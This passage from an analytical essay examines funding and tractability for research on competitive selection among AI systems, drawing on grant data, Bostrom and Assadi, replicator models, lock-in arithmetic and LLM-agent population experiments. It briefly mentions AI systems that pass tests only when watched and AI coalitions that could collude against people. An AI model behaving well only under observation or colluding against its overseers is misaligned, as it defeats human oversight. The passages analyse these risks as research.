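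Macroscopic has supported cooperative AI for years. EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* (2023), which uses an earlier name for the organisation, records 2021 commitments of $15 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation and $3 million to Vincent Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* (2026) also lists the misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people and the welfare of AI systems among the organisation's interests. The $100 million in Manifund's table is probably too high for AI safety grants, because Idealist's *Macroscopic Ventures* gives the same figure as the maximum for grants and investments combined, including some for animal welfare.

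The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes money from Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Dustin Moskovitz, has no separate budget for interacting agents either. In its main 2026 round it recommended $63.1 million across 115 grants. Tallinn's priorities include speed limits for AI development, liability laws and veto committees. Such measures would restrain competition among developers, even if their supporters only wanted to prevent an imminent catastrophe.

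SFF also offers a prize of $5 million to $20 million for getting rival AI laboratories to inspect one another under independent supervision. The inspections are meant to prevent security failures such as leaks from a laboratory. If they worked, developers could later use them to check that nobody was breaking an agreement to limit competition. On a generous reading, some money for reducing the risk of acute catastrophes therefore also helps with selection, though under 80,000 Hours' rule about direct effort it would count toward tractability.

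Manifund has no heading for research on gradual disempowerment, so an analyst would have to look for such grants one by one. Two of the funds it describes list related interests. The GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin, to which the investor Jan Beckers has committed €50 million over three to seven years, lists AI's gradual effects on human development and social behaviour. The Transformative AI Fund, the successor to the Long-Term Future Fund, lists governance after human-level AI arrives, but it had published no grants by November.

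Other sources are smaller or less specific. Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* has covered multi-agent security, particularly preventing collusion. The Alignment Project, a pooled fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute, has more than £27 million for fields including economics and game theory, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

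### Is the field short of money or of people?

A share of 0.5 per cent is small, but a field of 40 people needs only $8 million a year at $200,000 each. Doubling the field would cost another $8 million, or 0.4 per cent of the money expected for AI safety in 2026, and any of the larger funders could afford that. If the field stays small, either the funders don't think the work is worthwhile or they can't find people and projects to support.

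The Cooperative AI Foundation's experience suggests a lack of projects. In 2024 it received slightly more than 350 applications for research grants and funded three, for a total of £657,000, with two more awaiting revision. It ended the year with £2.72 million in reserves, although its policy requires only about £150,000. It had also struggled to spend its money before 2024. Figures in the Charity Commission's *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* add up to £6.8 million of income and £4.2 million of spending from 2022 to 2024.

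A success rate below 1 per cent could also mean that the foundation didn't explain clearly what it wanted. It has since made its guidelines more specific and added a grants track for people early in their careers. Its PhD fellowships drew a higher share of suitable applications. At the initial stage, the foundation judged about 45 of the 150 applications (30 per cent) to be relevant and of high quality. It offered places to 16 of these applicants and full funding to eight. So there seem to be plenty of promising students, but few established researchers with a project that the foundation wants to fund.

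In some other parts of AI safety, money was clearly short. Grantmaking.ai, a new scheme hosted by Manifund, had $1 million to give and received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91 projects and the scheme funded 33, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from it. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which serves another very small field, drew more than 100 applicants in its first round and gave eight of them a total of $132,000. A modest fund for work on selection might attract applicants in the same way, but nobody seems to have tried one.

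Larger funders, by contrast, have too few good organisations to support. Project Tailwind, which Coefficient launched in September 2026, is evidence of this. It invites people to found new AI safety organisations and offers from $200,000 to start one up to more than $200 million to expand it.

Grantmaking staff are scarce too. The staff figures in Manifund's table sum to about 140 FTEs, or $13 million per person in 2026. At that rate, a $300,000 grant would get about five working days of one person's time. That may be enough to renew a familiar programme for a year, but it is hardly enough when the grantmaker first has to learn the field and find a competent reviewer. Small, unfamiliar fields therefore lose out on funding even when funders have nothing against them.

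Shortages of projects and grantmakers could explain much of the low share. So could the terms of the joint call, which exclude much of the relevant work. The low share is therefore weaker evidence that the work is hopeless.

### The expected inflow

Much more money may be coming, because the OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI and the founders of Anthropic have become very rich on paper. Nan Ransohoff estimates that the new philanthropic wealth comes to roughly $370 billion before any deductions, and could support spending of $37 billion to $100 billion a year on all causes (cited in PierreChuzeville 2026, *AI safety philanthropic capital*). PierreChuzeville also estimates how much would reach AI safety in a strict sense, after allowing for when the owners can sell their shares, how fast they give, and which causes they choose.

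In PierreChuzeville's base case, which is presented as a scenario and not a forecast, annual funding rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028 and stays about level until 2035. The field can responsibly use only $0.92 billion of the 2028 money. By 2032 about $20 billion has gone unused, and the field doesn't catch up with its funding until 2033. The jump depends entirely on two sources of wealth that the model assumes will become available in 2028. A change of one percentage point in the Anthropic founders' combined ownership changes annual funding by about $326 million.

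The starting figures are also doubtful. In the model, AI safety funding in 2025 is $0.22 billion, against $0.57 billion in Manifund's table. Its estimate of how much the field can use in 2028 is also lower than what funders already plan to give in 2026. Part of the gap must come from PierreChuzeville's stricter definition of AI safety, and funders may now be committing money faster than anyone can spend it well. Still, by October, Coefficient alone had visible commitments of more than $0.5 billion for 2026, so the 2028 estimate looks low.

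On the other hand, the model may overstate how fast the field can grow. It has capacity rising from $0.92 billion in 2028 to $14.86 billion in 2035, which requires growth of nearly 50 per cent a year. McAleese's data imply that the number of technical researchers grows by 21 to 26 per cent a year. If capacity grew only that fast, the field could not use $6.84 billion a year until the late 2030s. Spending more per person, especially on computing, would shorten the wait. This may have begun already, since the money in Manifund's table rises from about $0.5 million per FTE in 2025 to $1.3 million in 2026, though actual spending may differ.

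The inflow would have odd effects on neglectedness. The next table compares AI safety as a whole with work on interacting agents, using 80,000 Hours' scale, on which a tenfold difference in spending changes the neglectedness score by two points. The spending figure for interacting agents is the $10 million call, counted as if the partners paid it all in one year, plus the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2024 spending.

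| Measure | AI safety as a whole | Interacting agents | Ratio | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 2025 | 1,100 FTEs | 40 FTEs | 27 | 2.9 |
| Dollars, 2026 | $1,852m | $12m | 154 | 4.4 |
| Dollars, 2026, adding all of ARIA's programme to both sides | $1,917m | $77m | 25 | 2.8 |
| Dollars, 2028, if the whole inflow counts | $6,840m | $12m | 570 | 5.5 |
| Dollars, 2028, if only usable money counts | $920m | $12m | 77 | 3.8 |

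Measured in dollars, the lead exceeds the 4 points that 80,000 Hours requires for a confident ranking, but it falls well below that threshold when ARIA's programme is included. The inflow raises the lead to 5.5 points without any change in the work on interacting agents. The lead measured in people is steadier because promised money doesn't immediately add researchers.

The two measures also lead to different advice. Suppose that the field has 40 competent researchers at $200,000 each and nobody else to hire. Then $8 million a year pays for all of them, and more money adds nothing, however large the ratio in the table. One more researcher would still make as much difference as the headcount implies, and could easily find funding. If instead there are good applicants whom nobody has funded, $200,000 pays for one more researcher and is worth as much as that researcher's work.

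If the inflow arrives and multi-agent safety gets the same 0.5 per cent share as in the 2026 call, it will receive about $37 million a year. That would pay for 185 researchers, more than four times the present number. The field would look just as neglected by its share of the budget, but it would have more money than it could use.

Donors can pay to train more researchers, but the training takes years. A student who started a PhD in 2025 will finish around 2029 or 2030. In 2024, the Cooperative AI Foundation turned down about 29 applicants it had rated highly. If the £278,000 it recorded for fellowships that year covers one year for its eight fully funded students, supporting those 29 as well would cost about another £1 million a year. Donors who want researchers to be ready when the large sums arrive would have to start paying for their training now.

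## Theoretical arguments about whether early action can change the outcome

More researchers and money will achieve little if nothing people do now can change how selection turns out. Two theoretical treatments of the problem make early action look unpromising because the remedies they describe are so large: a world order that can restrain competition everywhere, or a technological shift that makes competition harmless. This conclusion rests on a few assumptions, some of which we can test with simple arithmetic.

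### The case for a single authority

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that unchecked competition could gradually eliminate everything people value, even as civilisation grew richer and more complex. His main example is uploads, working copies of human minds on computers. An upload could outsource its arithmetic to a specialist firm, then its use of language, and finally the decisions about its own life. Uploads that preferred to do these things themselves would be less efficient and be outcompeted. The result could be a sophisticated economy in which nobody is conscious. In a second scenario, the workers stay conscious, but competition leaves them no time for anything except drudgery.

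Bostrom calls minds that keep both consciousness and pursuits such as friendship, art and play "eudaemonic agents". They could lose without dying out if strict property rights let them keep everything they own while more efficient rivals took all the new resources. He still counts this as a disaster, because those resources could have supported worthwhile lives.

The first of the two remedies he considers is to stop dangerous variants from arising. Error-correcting codes could prevent random copying mistakes, but minds also change when they learn, gain new abilities or combine with others, and preventing all of that would require a completely static society. The population also already contains the variants he fears, since some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. Prevention, such as laws against building powerful AI with goals hostile to human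 values, could therefore only be a supplement.

The other remedy is to change which traits succeed. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds, so that outsourcing continued only where it brought the greatest returns. Bostrom gives three reasons why a free market wouldn't protect these minds on its own. More productive rivals might rob them or capture the legislature. The minds' descendants might want other things. Many people would like such minds to exist in the distant future, but each would leave it to others to pay.

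A country that adopted this policy alone would be at a disadvantage to its rivals, so selection would resume among countries. Governments that foresaw this might drop the policy before they fell behind. Bostrom concludes from this that only a singleton could control evolution. A singleton is a single decision-making order at the top level of the world that can prevent competition it does not want.

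This conclusion is less drastic than it sounds because he defines a singleton so broadly. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a self-enforcing moral code. Almost any arrangement by which the world's powers permanently restrained competition would qualify. The claim that only a singleton would work is therefore partly true by definition, and it gives little guidance on which kind to aim for.

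Bostrom sees no strong reason either to believe or to reject the assumption that evolution leads to a bad outcome by default. Even if the assumption is true, he treats what to do now as a separate question, because a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

### Three ways to avoid an evolutionary future

Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition drives in a direction almost no one would have chosen, with the spread of farming as his historical precedent. The term is neutral about whether such a future would be bad. He identifies three conditions, any one of which could prevent it:

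- A world government could ban practices that bring a military or economic advantage but have unwanted long-run effects.
- Strong multilateral coordination could let separate powers agree on the same bans and enforce them on one another.
- A strong defensive advantage could make territory so easy to hold that a group could ignore its rivals and live as it liked.

None of these guarantees success, since a world government might misuse its power or do nothing. But Assadi finds it hard to see how humanity could avoid an evolutionary future if all three were missing. This gives a lower bound on the probability:

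$$P(E)\;\ge\;P(\text{no } G)\times P(\text{no } C\mid \text{no } G)\times P(\text{no } D\mid \text{no } G,\ \text{no } C)$$

Here $E$ is an evolutionary future, $G$ a world government, $C$ strong coordination and $D$ a strong defensive advantage. With made-up probabilities of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the bound is 10.5 per cent. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi put his own bound at about one tenth. The host had expected a higher figure, and Assadi agreed that the true probability of an evolutionary future would be higher for anyone who thinks a world government would fail to prevent one. The formula assumes that neither extinction nor an AI takeover happens first.

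The bound shows why any single intervention has a limited effect. If diplomats in the made-up case raised the chance of strong coordination from 50 to 52 per cent, the bound would fall only from 10.5 to about 10.1 per cent, because coordination makes no difference where a world government or a defensive advantage would have sufficed anyway. Even that overstates the gain if the powers coordinate but restrain the wrong things.

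A defensive advantage is probably the hardest of the three to bring about. He said on Hear This Idea that it depends on what people invent, which nobody controls much. The expansion of the universe might eventually provide one, since it will cut groups of galaxies off from each other in tens of billions of years. Before then, fast projectiles from any direction might favour attackers. A defensive advantage also would not stop a race for unclaimed territory. If whoever reached a star first could keep it for ever, selection would still favour those who cared most about reaching stars.

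A world government would be easier to plan for, but dangerous. Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that a global tyranny could be unusually stable, because its rulers and subjects would have no freer country to compare it with. A world government would also have to last, since even one that ruled for a million years would cover only a small fraction of the time for which the Earth can support life. The host of Hear This Idea pointed out that harmful competition could restart among factions inside the government while it lasted.

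Assadi thinks coordination may be worth promoting, partly because it would also reduce the risk of war. He draws on the political scientist James Fearon, who identified two reasons why even rational states fail to reach agreements. They have private information, such as how long they would be willing to fight, and they can't guarantee that they will keep an agreement later. For example, a country that received 60 per cent of a disputed territory by treaty might use its new strength to demand the rest. Reliable lie detection would help with private information. It would help with commitment if states placed large sums in escrow and forfeited them for breaking the treaty.

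Rivals might also build machines together to enforce their treaties, but each would have to trust the other's engineers. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest in which entrants had to write innocent-looking software for checking dismantled nuclear weapons and hide a flaw in it. The winning program would accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for destroying weapons it had kept. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to avoid this problem by showing each other their code, but if those systems resemble today's neural networks, their code may be almost as hard to interpret as a brain.

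Bostrom and Assadi disagree less than they seem to, because a stable alliance of powers, which Assadi classes as multilateral coordination, also counts as a singleton in Bostrom's sense. Assadi's only substantive addition is defensive advantage, which is the condition that people can influence least.

Assadi also doubts that anyone can do much about value erosion, meaning the loss of most of the future's potential value to competition. He measures tractability as a difference in probability:

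$$\text{Tractability}=P(\text{value erosion})-P(\text{value erosion}\mid\text{an effort to stop it})$$

This concerns the best effort that people could reasonably make, rather than the share of a problem that doubling resources would solve. He expects that effort to make little difference, because value erosion is most likely if decision makers have little power over history, and in that case they could do little to prevent it.

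This objection is a good one, as an invented example shows. Suppose that two views of history are equally likely. On the first, competition decides nearly everything, so the risk of value erosion is 90 per cent and no effort changes it. On the second, decisions matter, and a serious effort would cut the risk from 20 to 10 per cent. The overall risk is 55 per cent, and the effort lowers it to 50. An analyst who assumed that effort could halve the overall risk would expect a reduction of 27.5 points, 5.5 times the actual figure. Still, a reduction of five points would be large for a problem of this scale, and the objection makes the work hopeless only for someone who is certain of the first view.

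### A population with two variants

Replicator models, a standard tool of evolutionary game theory, show what kinds of action could make a lasting difference. In a simple example, a population of AI systems has two variants, one friendly to people and one unfriendly. In each generation (one round of copying and replacement), owners copy the unfriendly variant slightly more. If the unfriendly variant multiplies by $w$, the friendly one multiplies by $(1-s)w$, where $s$ is the friendly variant's growth disadvantage.

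The calculation is simplest with odds, the ratio of friendly systems to unfriendly ones. A friendly share of 99 per cent means odds of 99 to 1. The overall growth rate $w$ affects both variants equally, so it cancels, and after $n$ generations the odds are

$$O_n=O_0(1-s)^n$$

The friendly share reaches 50 per cent when the odds reach 1, which takes

$$n=\frac{\ln O_0}{-\ln(1-s)}$$

generations. With odds of 99 and a disadvantage of 1 per cent, that is 4.595 divided by 0.01005, or about 457.

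| Friendly share at the start | Growth disadvantage | Generations until the share is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 457 |
| 99.9% | 1% | 687 |
| 99% | 0.5% | 917 |
| 99% | None | Never |

Starting with friendly systems at 99.9 per cent of the population means removing nine tenths of the unfriendly systems before the process begins, but this delays the decline by only 230 generations. Removing nine tenths of the remainder adds about the same delay again. Halving the friendly systems' disadvantage doubles the original time, and abolishing it stops the decline. If a rule made the unfriendly variant grow 1 per cent more slowly instead, friendly systems could start at 1 per cent of the population and reach half of it in 457 generations. Changing the rules of competition can therefore change the outcome, whereas changing the starting values only delays it.

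Even if every system were friendly at first, the population would not stay that way if new unfriendly variants kept appearing. Suppose that in each generation one friendly copy in a million turns out unfriendly. If friendly systems have the same 1 per cent disadvantage, unfriendly ones make up half the population after about 920 generations. This supports Bostrom's view that prevention can't work alone.

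The value of the extra time depends on how often owners replace their systems. If they replace them once a year, 230 generations take 230 years, which is longer than most political institutions have lasted. If they replace them weekly, 230 generations take less than four and a half years.

In the same model, a rule with a permanent gap only delays the spread of unfriendly systems, however well it works at first. Suppose that 1 per cent of the systems are unfriendly and a law removes their growth advantage, but one unfriendly system in ten evades the law, and its copies inherit the trick. The law-abiding ones now grow no faster than the friendly ones. The evaders start at 0.1 per cent of the population and keep their full advantage, so they reach half of it after 687 generations. The law achieves exactly as much as removing nine tenths of the unfriendly systems at the start. This limitation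 is a better argument for a singleton than any distrust of governments, but the model leaves out the possibility that regulators notice the gap and close it.

How urgently the world would need a singleton depends on how fast selection works. Suppose two countries have economies of equal size, but one protects what it values and so ends each year 1 per cent smaller than it otherwise would have. By the same formula, the careful country's share of their combined output takes 219 years to fall to 10 per cent. Bostrom is right that this country loses in the end, but two centuries is plenty of time to negotiate. He expects the process to be much faster among digital minds, which could double in number within days.

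### Does friendliness have to be a handicap?

All of these results depend on some values being at a competitive disadvantage. *The Future of Darwinism* (Tomasik 2013) argues that some values need not be, and credits the argument to Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman, two researchers who write about AI and the long-run future. Anyone who cares about the distant future has a reason to gather and defend resources, whatever they want them for. An altruist who wants to fill the universe with happy people would compete just as hard as someone who wants to fill it with copies of themselves, and would start creating happy people only once no rival could interfere. On this view, altruists lost out in the past because they tended to help others straight away.

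If the argument is right, the disadvantage is close to zero and the friendly share barely falls. This would reverse the conclusion about starting values, because with no disadvantage a population that starts 99 per cent friendly stays at 99 per cent, and one that starts at 30 per cent stays at 30. Work on the goals of the first powerful AI systems would then have a permanent effect.

Tomasik accepts the argument in part. He thinks far-sighted altruism might survive, but only as a minority value, because corporations, governments and rich individuals with selfish aims can also plan strategically. Selfish people who expect to live a very long time would be just as patient as altruists. He also suspects that much of today's altruism comes from impulses that competition would remove. More generally, he distrusts theoretical arguments for dramatic change, since a clever writer can often build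 an equally convincing one for the opposite conclusion.

The patient-altruist argument is also limited to values that an agent can put off acting on, such as a plan for using distant galaxies. In the imaginary retail market of the first section, an honest sales agent loses a little money every time it recommends a cheaper product, and it can't postpone its honesty until its rivals have gone. Consciousness, leisure and candour towards customers have to survive during the competition, so they remain at a disadvantage if they make an agent less competitive. The argument therefore answers the worry about who will own the future much better than the worry about what daily life will be like during the competition.

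### Whether an early effect would last

A model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney deals with persistence, meaning how long the effect of an action lasts before other events erase it. Suppose that an action now has a probability $p$ of moving the world into a better state, which is worth $v$ more per year than the alternative. Later events can erase the difference, either by ruining the better state or by bringing it about anyway. If they occur at a constant rate $r$ per year, the difference survives to year $t$ with probability $e^{-rt}$. In its simplest form, the expected value of the action over $T$ years is

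$$V=pv\int_0^T e^{-rt}\,dt=pv\,\frac{1-e^{-rT}}{r}$$

If the future lasts a million years and the rate is 1 per cent a year, a successful action brings the equivalent of only 100 years of benefit. At a rate of 0.01 per cent, it brings the equivalent of 10,000 years. In a fuller version of the model, the yearly benefit grows as civilisation spreads through space, which gives more weight to the rare cases in which an effect survives for a very long time.

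This weakens the case for work on the values of AI systems. Preventing extinction has a fairly durable effect, because extinction is permanent and only another catastrophe can undo its prevention. But a change in a system's values can be lost if a developer retrains the system, a rival conquers its owners, or a new technology makes it obsolete. An analyst should therefore usually assume a higher rate $r$ for changes in values than for the prevention of extinction.

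Selection can also erase an effect, as the replicator example shows. Summed over all future generations, the friendly share equals about 458 generations of a wholly friendly population if it starts at 99 per cent, and about 687 if it starts at 99.9 per cent. The better start adds about 229 generations, whether the future lasts a thousand generations or a billion, but the benefit of removing the disadvantage keeps growing for as long as the future lasts.

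Lock-in would reverse this verdict. Suppose that after year $L$ nothing can erase an effect that has survived until then. The expected value becomes

$$V=pv\left[\frac{1-e^{-rL}}{r}+e^{-rL}(T-L)\right]$$

With the same million years and 1 per cent rate, if lock-in comes after 100 years, the expected benefit rises from 100 years to about 368,000 years. An early effect has a 37 per cent chance of surviving until lock-in, and if it does, it lasts for the rest of the million years. The expected benefit is about 6,800 years if lock-in comes after 500 years, and only about 145 years if it comes after 1,000. So the case for acting on values now depends heavily on whether lock-in comes within a century or two.

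Assadi argues that AI might make lock-in possible because AI systems could take over most work, make the important decisions and enforce the laws. Unlike human leaders, they need not age or die. Error correction could preserve their goals exactly, and someone could restore an earlier version if the goals drifted anyway, so whoever set those goals would have determined the future.

Competition could also produce lock-in. Assadi suggests that if technological progress ends, whatever practices are most competitive at that point may stay dominant indefinitely. Alternatively, competition may have changed what people and AI systems want, so that nobody wants to go back. Timing therefore also matters because lock-in would preserve the population that exists when it happens. In the example with a 1 per cent disadvantage, that population would still be 97 per cent friendly after 100 generations, but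 19 per cent friendly after 600.

Early lock-in is also a reason to work on acute catastrophes, because an AI takeover might itself lock in the future. Early lock-in makes it more valuable to influence the first powerful systems, but doesn't by itself favour work on selection over work on takeover.

### What people could actually do

Many proposals start with the AI systems' motivations. Developers could train systems to balance several moral outlooks instead of maximising one. A system might simulate a parliament in which each ethical theory has seats in proportion to its plausibility, and follow the result of the bargaining. Other proposals add constraints. Developers could build in a separate module that vetoes harmful actions, check whether a system's statements match its internal beliefs, or inspect its neural network for signs of a harmful plan.

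These measures mostly improve the starting values. If a veto reduces sales, developers who leave it out will gain on those who keep it. Tests can also be cheated, as when Volkswagen fitted cars with software that reduced emissions only during official tests. A selection process that rewards passing the test will favour systems that behave well only when someone is watching. A constraint changes the rules only when regulators make it compulsory and can check it during ordinary use.

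Cooperative institutions could change the rules of competition directly. Governments could license AI systems much as they certify aircraft, and sign treaties that limit competition among developers. AI systems might also form coalitions that make cheating unprofitable by punishing any member or outsider that cheats. But such a coalition could turn against people, who might have little to offer in return for its loyalty.

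"Gradual Disempowerment", by Kulveit and his co-authors, proposes several measures, which 80,000 Hours summarises. They include measuring how much influence people and AI systems have in the economy, culture and politics, requiring human oversight, taxing AI revenue progressively, and developing AI delegates that represent people's interests while remaining competitive. The paper also proposes stronger democratic processes, cultural norms that support human agency, and research on "ecosystem alignment", which aims to keep whole systems of people, institutions and AI aligned with human values.

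| Lever | What it acts on | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Better motivations | Starting values | Profitable retraining |
| Built-in vetoes and honesty checks | Starting values, or rules if compulsory | Developers leave them out |
| Licensing and treaties | Rules | Some countries stay outside |
| Coalitions of AI systems | Rules | Members collude against people |
| Measurement | Neither directly | Nobody acts on the results |
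| Compulsory human oversight | Rules | Firms move to laxer countries |
| Progressive tax on AI revenue | Rules, mainly between people and AI | Firms hide or relocate revenue |
| Competitive AI delegates | The growth disadvantage itself | Less scrupulous agents overtake them |

Some of these measures affect selection less than they appear to. A tax on all AI revenue makes human labour more competitive, but in the retail market it would fall on both the honest agents and the quiet ones, leaving the competition between them much as it was. Bostrom's tax is better aimed because it treats different kinds of agent differently, though tax inspectors would have to tell them apart. Oversight rules can also have this weakness. If one country requires human approval for important decisions and its competitors don't, it adds to the disadvantage of the systems it wants to protect.

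Measurement has to start early and track the difference in growth rates, not just the friendly share. In the example population, the difference is 1 per cent from the first generation onwards, but the friendly share falls only from 99 to 93 per cent over the first 200 generations, then loses another 43 points in the next 257. Anyone who tracked only the share would see little cause for alarm until the decline was well under way.

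AI delegates are the most interesting item, because they could reduce the disadvantage without a world government. If a delegate that serves its user honestly is also as good at negotiating and trading as any other agent, people will choose it for ordinary commercial reasons. This would work best where customers can recognise honesty and will pay for it. Someone would still need to enforce a rule where dishonesty is profitable and customers don't notice it.

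Technical researchers can improve motivations and constraints largely by themselves, but this mostly delays the outcome. Changing the outcome usually requires many governments or firms to act together. Researchers can still help by designing reliable inspections or ways for AI systems to prove what they have committed to. Such tools would make an agreement easier to reach, but governments might still not sign one.

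### Successful research and a solved problem

It is much easier to see how someone could make progress in studying selection than how anyone could control it. People who work on gradual disempowerment have suggested many small research projects. Among other things, a newcomer could:

- study historical cases in which property rights broke down, and ask whether human owners could rely on them in an economy run by AI;
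- work out the best version of the claim that people could keep their share of wealth by investing in AI companies, as investors in index funds keep pace with the market;
- propose indicators of declining human influence and test whether anyone could measure them;
- compare how a single national AI laboratory would affect the risks of a race, a coup and the gradual loss of citizens' power;
- design benchmarks that reward AI systems for working well with people instead of replacing them;
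- simulate hundreds of AI agents and observe which ideas spread among them.

A capable undergraduate could probably make useful progress on several of these in 10 to 20 hours. On Hear This Idea, Assadi added some harder questions, including whether future AI systems could give one another formal proofs that they will keep their promises, and whether countries' policies are really converging. A general theory of how groups of agents come to have goals of their own would be the hardest, and researchers may need help from more advanced AI to develop it.

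A finished paper on any of these topics counts as successful research, but it reduces the problem only if someone with enough power uses the result. The tractability ratio in the first section refers to progress on the problem, so estimating it from how quickly papers appear will give a figure that is far too high.

Suppose that doubling the field would raise the chance of finding a workable way to regulate selection from 20 to 40 per cent, which would make the research highly tractable. Suppose also that a method, once found, would have a 2 per cent chance of being adopted by governments widely enough to solve the problem. Doubling the field would then solve 0.4 per cent of the problem in expectation, a twenty-fifth of the 10 per cent assumed in the earlier comparisons. In those comparisons, a newcomer to the field made 27 times as much difference as a newcomer to AI safety as a whole, using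 the middle headcount of 40 people. This discount alone would cancel nearly all of that advantage.

Research on acute catastrophes needs a similar discount, but probably a smaller one. A single laboratory can often adopt a better method of testing or controlling its models without waiting for its competitors, whereas a limit on competition works only if nearly everyone observes it. The largest laboratories also already employ people to adopt such methods.

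The invented 2 per cent matters as much as the research, because raising it to 4 per cent would double the value of every successful project. Work on inspections, escrow and credible commitments might do that even if it did not address selection. A newcomer who wants to change the outcome may therefore do better to work on how rivals make and keep agreements than on how populations of AI systems evolve.

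## Experiments with populations of AI agents

In the replicator example, changing the rules of competition altered which systems won, while better starting values only delayed the result. Researchers can now test such claims on populations of AI agents, which are programs that give a language model a description of their situation and act on its output. An experimenter can vary the agents' initial dispositions, the rules for their interactions, or the mix of agents.

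### Generosity over ten generations

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 agents play a giving game, each starting with 10 units of a resource. In each of 12 rounds, the agents met in random pairs. The donor in each pair gave up as much as it chose, and the recipient received double that amount. Everyone gets richer if everyone gives, but any single agent does better by keeping what it has. No two agents met twice, so they couldn't repay favours directly. But donors saw how much the recipient had given in the round before, and how much that recipient's partner had given earlier, going back three rounds at most.

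The six richest agents then survived, and six new ones replaced the rest. The new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then wrote modified versions for themselves. Each run lasted ten generations, and all its agents used the same model. There were five runs each with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Newer models have since replaced all three.

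Only the Claude populations got reliably richer over the generations. In each model's best run, the average share given away rose by 4.35 per cent per generation with Claude and by 1.23 per cent with Gemini, and fell by 1.65 per cent with GPT-4o.

Even with Claude, cooperation took off in only three of the five runs. First-generation agents gave away 50, 53 and 54 per cent on average in those three, and 44 and 47 per cent in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect a threshold of early generosity below which a population ends up giving little. If they are right, initial dispositions can change the outcome as well as delay it. Friendly systems had a fixed disadvantage in the replicator example, but here generous agents do better when more of the others reward generosity, so a population could settle at either extreme depending on where it starts. The evidence is thin because, with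 only five runs, there is a one in ten chance that the two least generous starts would match the two failures by luck alone.

Vallinder and Hughes also let donors give up some of their own resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Final wealth rose with Claude, hardly changed with GPT-4o and fell sharply with Gemini, whose agents punished each other in 14 per cent of encounters. Claude agents did so in 0.06 per cent, or about four times across all five runs. The threat alone may have kept them generous, but the Claude runs varied so much that, with only five runs with punishment and five without, the rise could be due to chance. The fall with Gemini is more credible, and it means that a rule that looks safe with one model could be damaging with another.

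When donors had less information about the recipient's reputation (one step of its history instead of three), cooperation grew less among Claude agents, and the modest gains among Gemini agents disappeared. Changing the multiplier on gifts from 2 to 1.5 or 3 did not qualitatively change the results.

It is unclear how much of this was due to selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If a model tends to make every strategy more generous when rewriting it, giving will rise even when the survivors are chosen at random. Vallinder and Hughes did no runs with randomly chosen survivors, so they couldn't rule out this explanation.

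### Markets that select for accuracy or brevity

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included that control. In each run, 20 agents spent 25 rounds on arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. All used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

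In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In another, mistakes were free, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. In the control, the researchers removed two random agents each round and copied random ones. They ran each version ten times. The agents never learned the payment rule or their results, and had no memory, so they couldn't plan around the market.

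| Version | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Replacements per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes cost money | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | About 19 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | About 50 |
| Random replacement | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 50 |

The payment rule had a large effect on the population's accuracy, raising it in the market that fined mistakes and lowering it in the market that charged for tokens. Accuracy also rose in the control, apparently because the model that reworded the prompts tended to add instructions to work carefully, although with ten runs the rise was not statistically significant. Compared with the control, accuracy ended 27 percentage points higher in the first market and 57 points lower in the second. Roughly half of the first market's gain could therefore have come from the rewording, though this estimate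 is probably too high because the control had more than twice as many replacements.

The collapse in the token market is the more worrying result. The market didn't reward wrong answers, but agents that wrote less also did less of the working, and the correlation between tokens and accuracy across all 1,751 agents was 0.82. Selecting for brevity therefore also selected against accuracy. By the end, surviving prompts contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator". A government that taxed or subsidised one trait of AI systems could cause similar damage, and it would notice only if it also measured traits the rule didn't cover.

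Selection in these markets was extremely strong. An agent with the average starting accuracy lost 215 units a round in the first market, and one with the average token use lost 209 in the second, so either would be bankrupt after five rounds. By contrast, the disadvantage in the replicator example was 1 per cent. The experiment shows that a harsh rule can transform a population before all its original members have been replaced, but it gives little evidence of how fast a mild rule would work.

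It also doesn't show how long the change would last under a different rule, because Pilgrim and colleagues never switched the rule during a run. In eight of the ten token runs, every agent at the end descended from a single founder. A population with so little variety left would have to rely on new mutations to recover. Rewording seems to favour accuracy, so this population might well recover, but a trait that rewording doesn't favour could be gone for much longer.

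### Group size and the reach of competition

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran selection for much longer in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They simulated 512 people, each using an AI assistant that was built on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini and instructed to be either Collective or Selfish. The models wrote 9,216 strategies in advance as code, so the simulation needed no further calls to a model and could run for 2,000 generations, 100 times for each condition.

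The assistants played three games. In one, players chose whether to contribute to a public good. In another, a disaster struck unless enough players contributed. In the third, they harvested a shared resource that could run out. After each generation, every user looked at one other user and was more likely to copy that user's model and instructions if that user had earned more. A few users switched at random.

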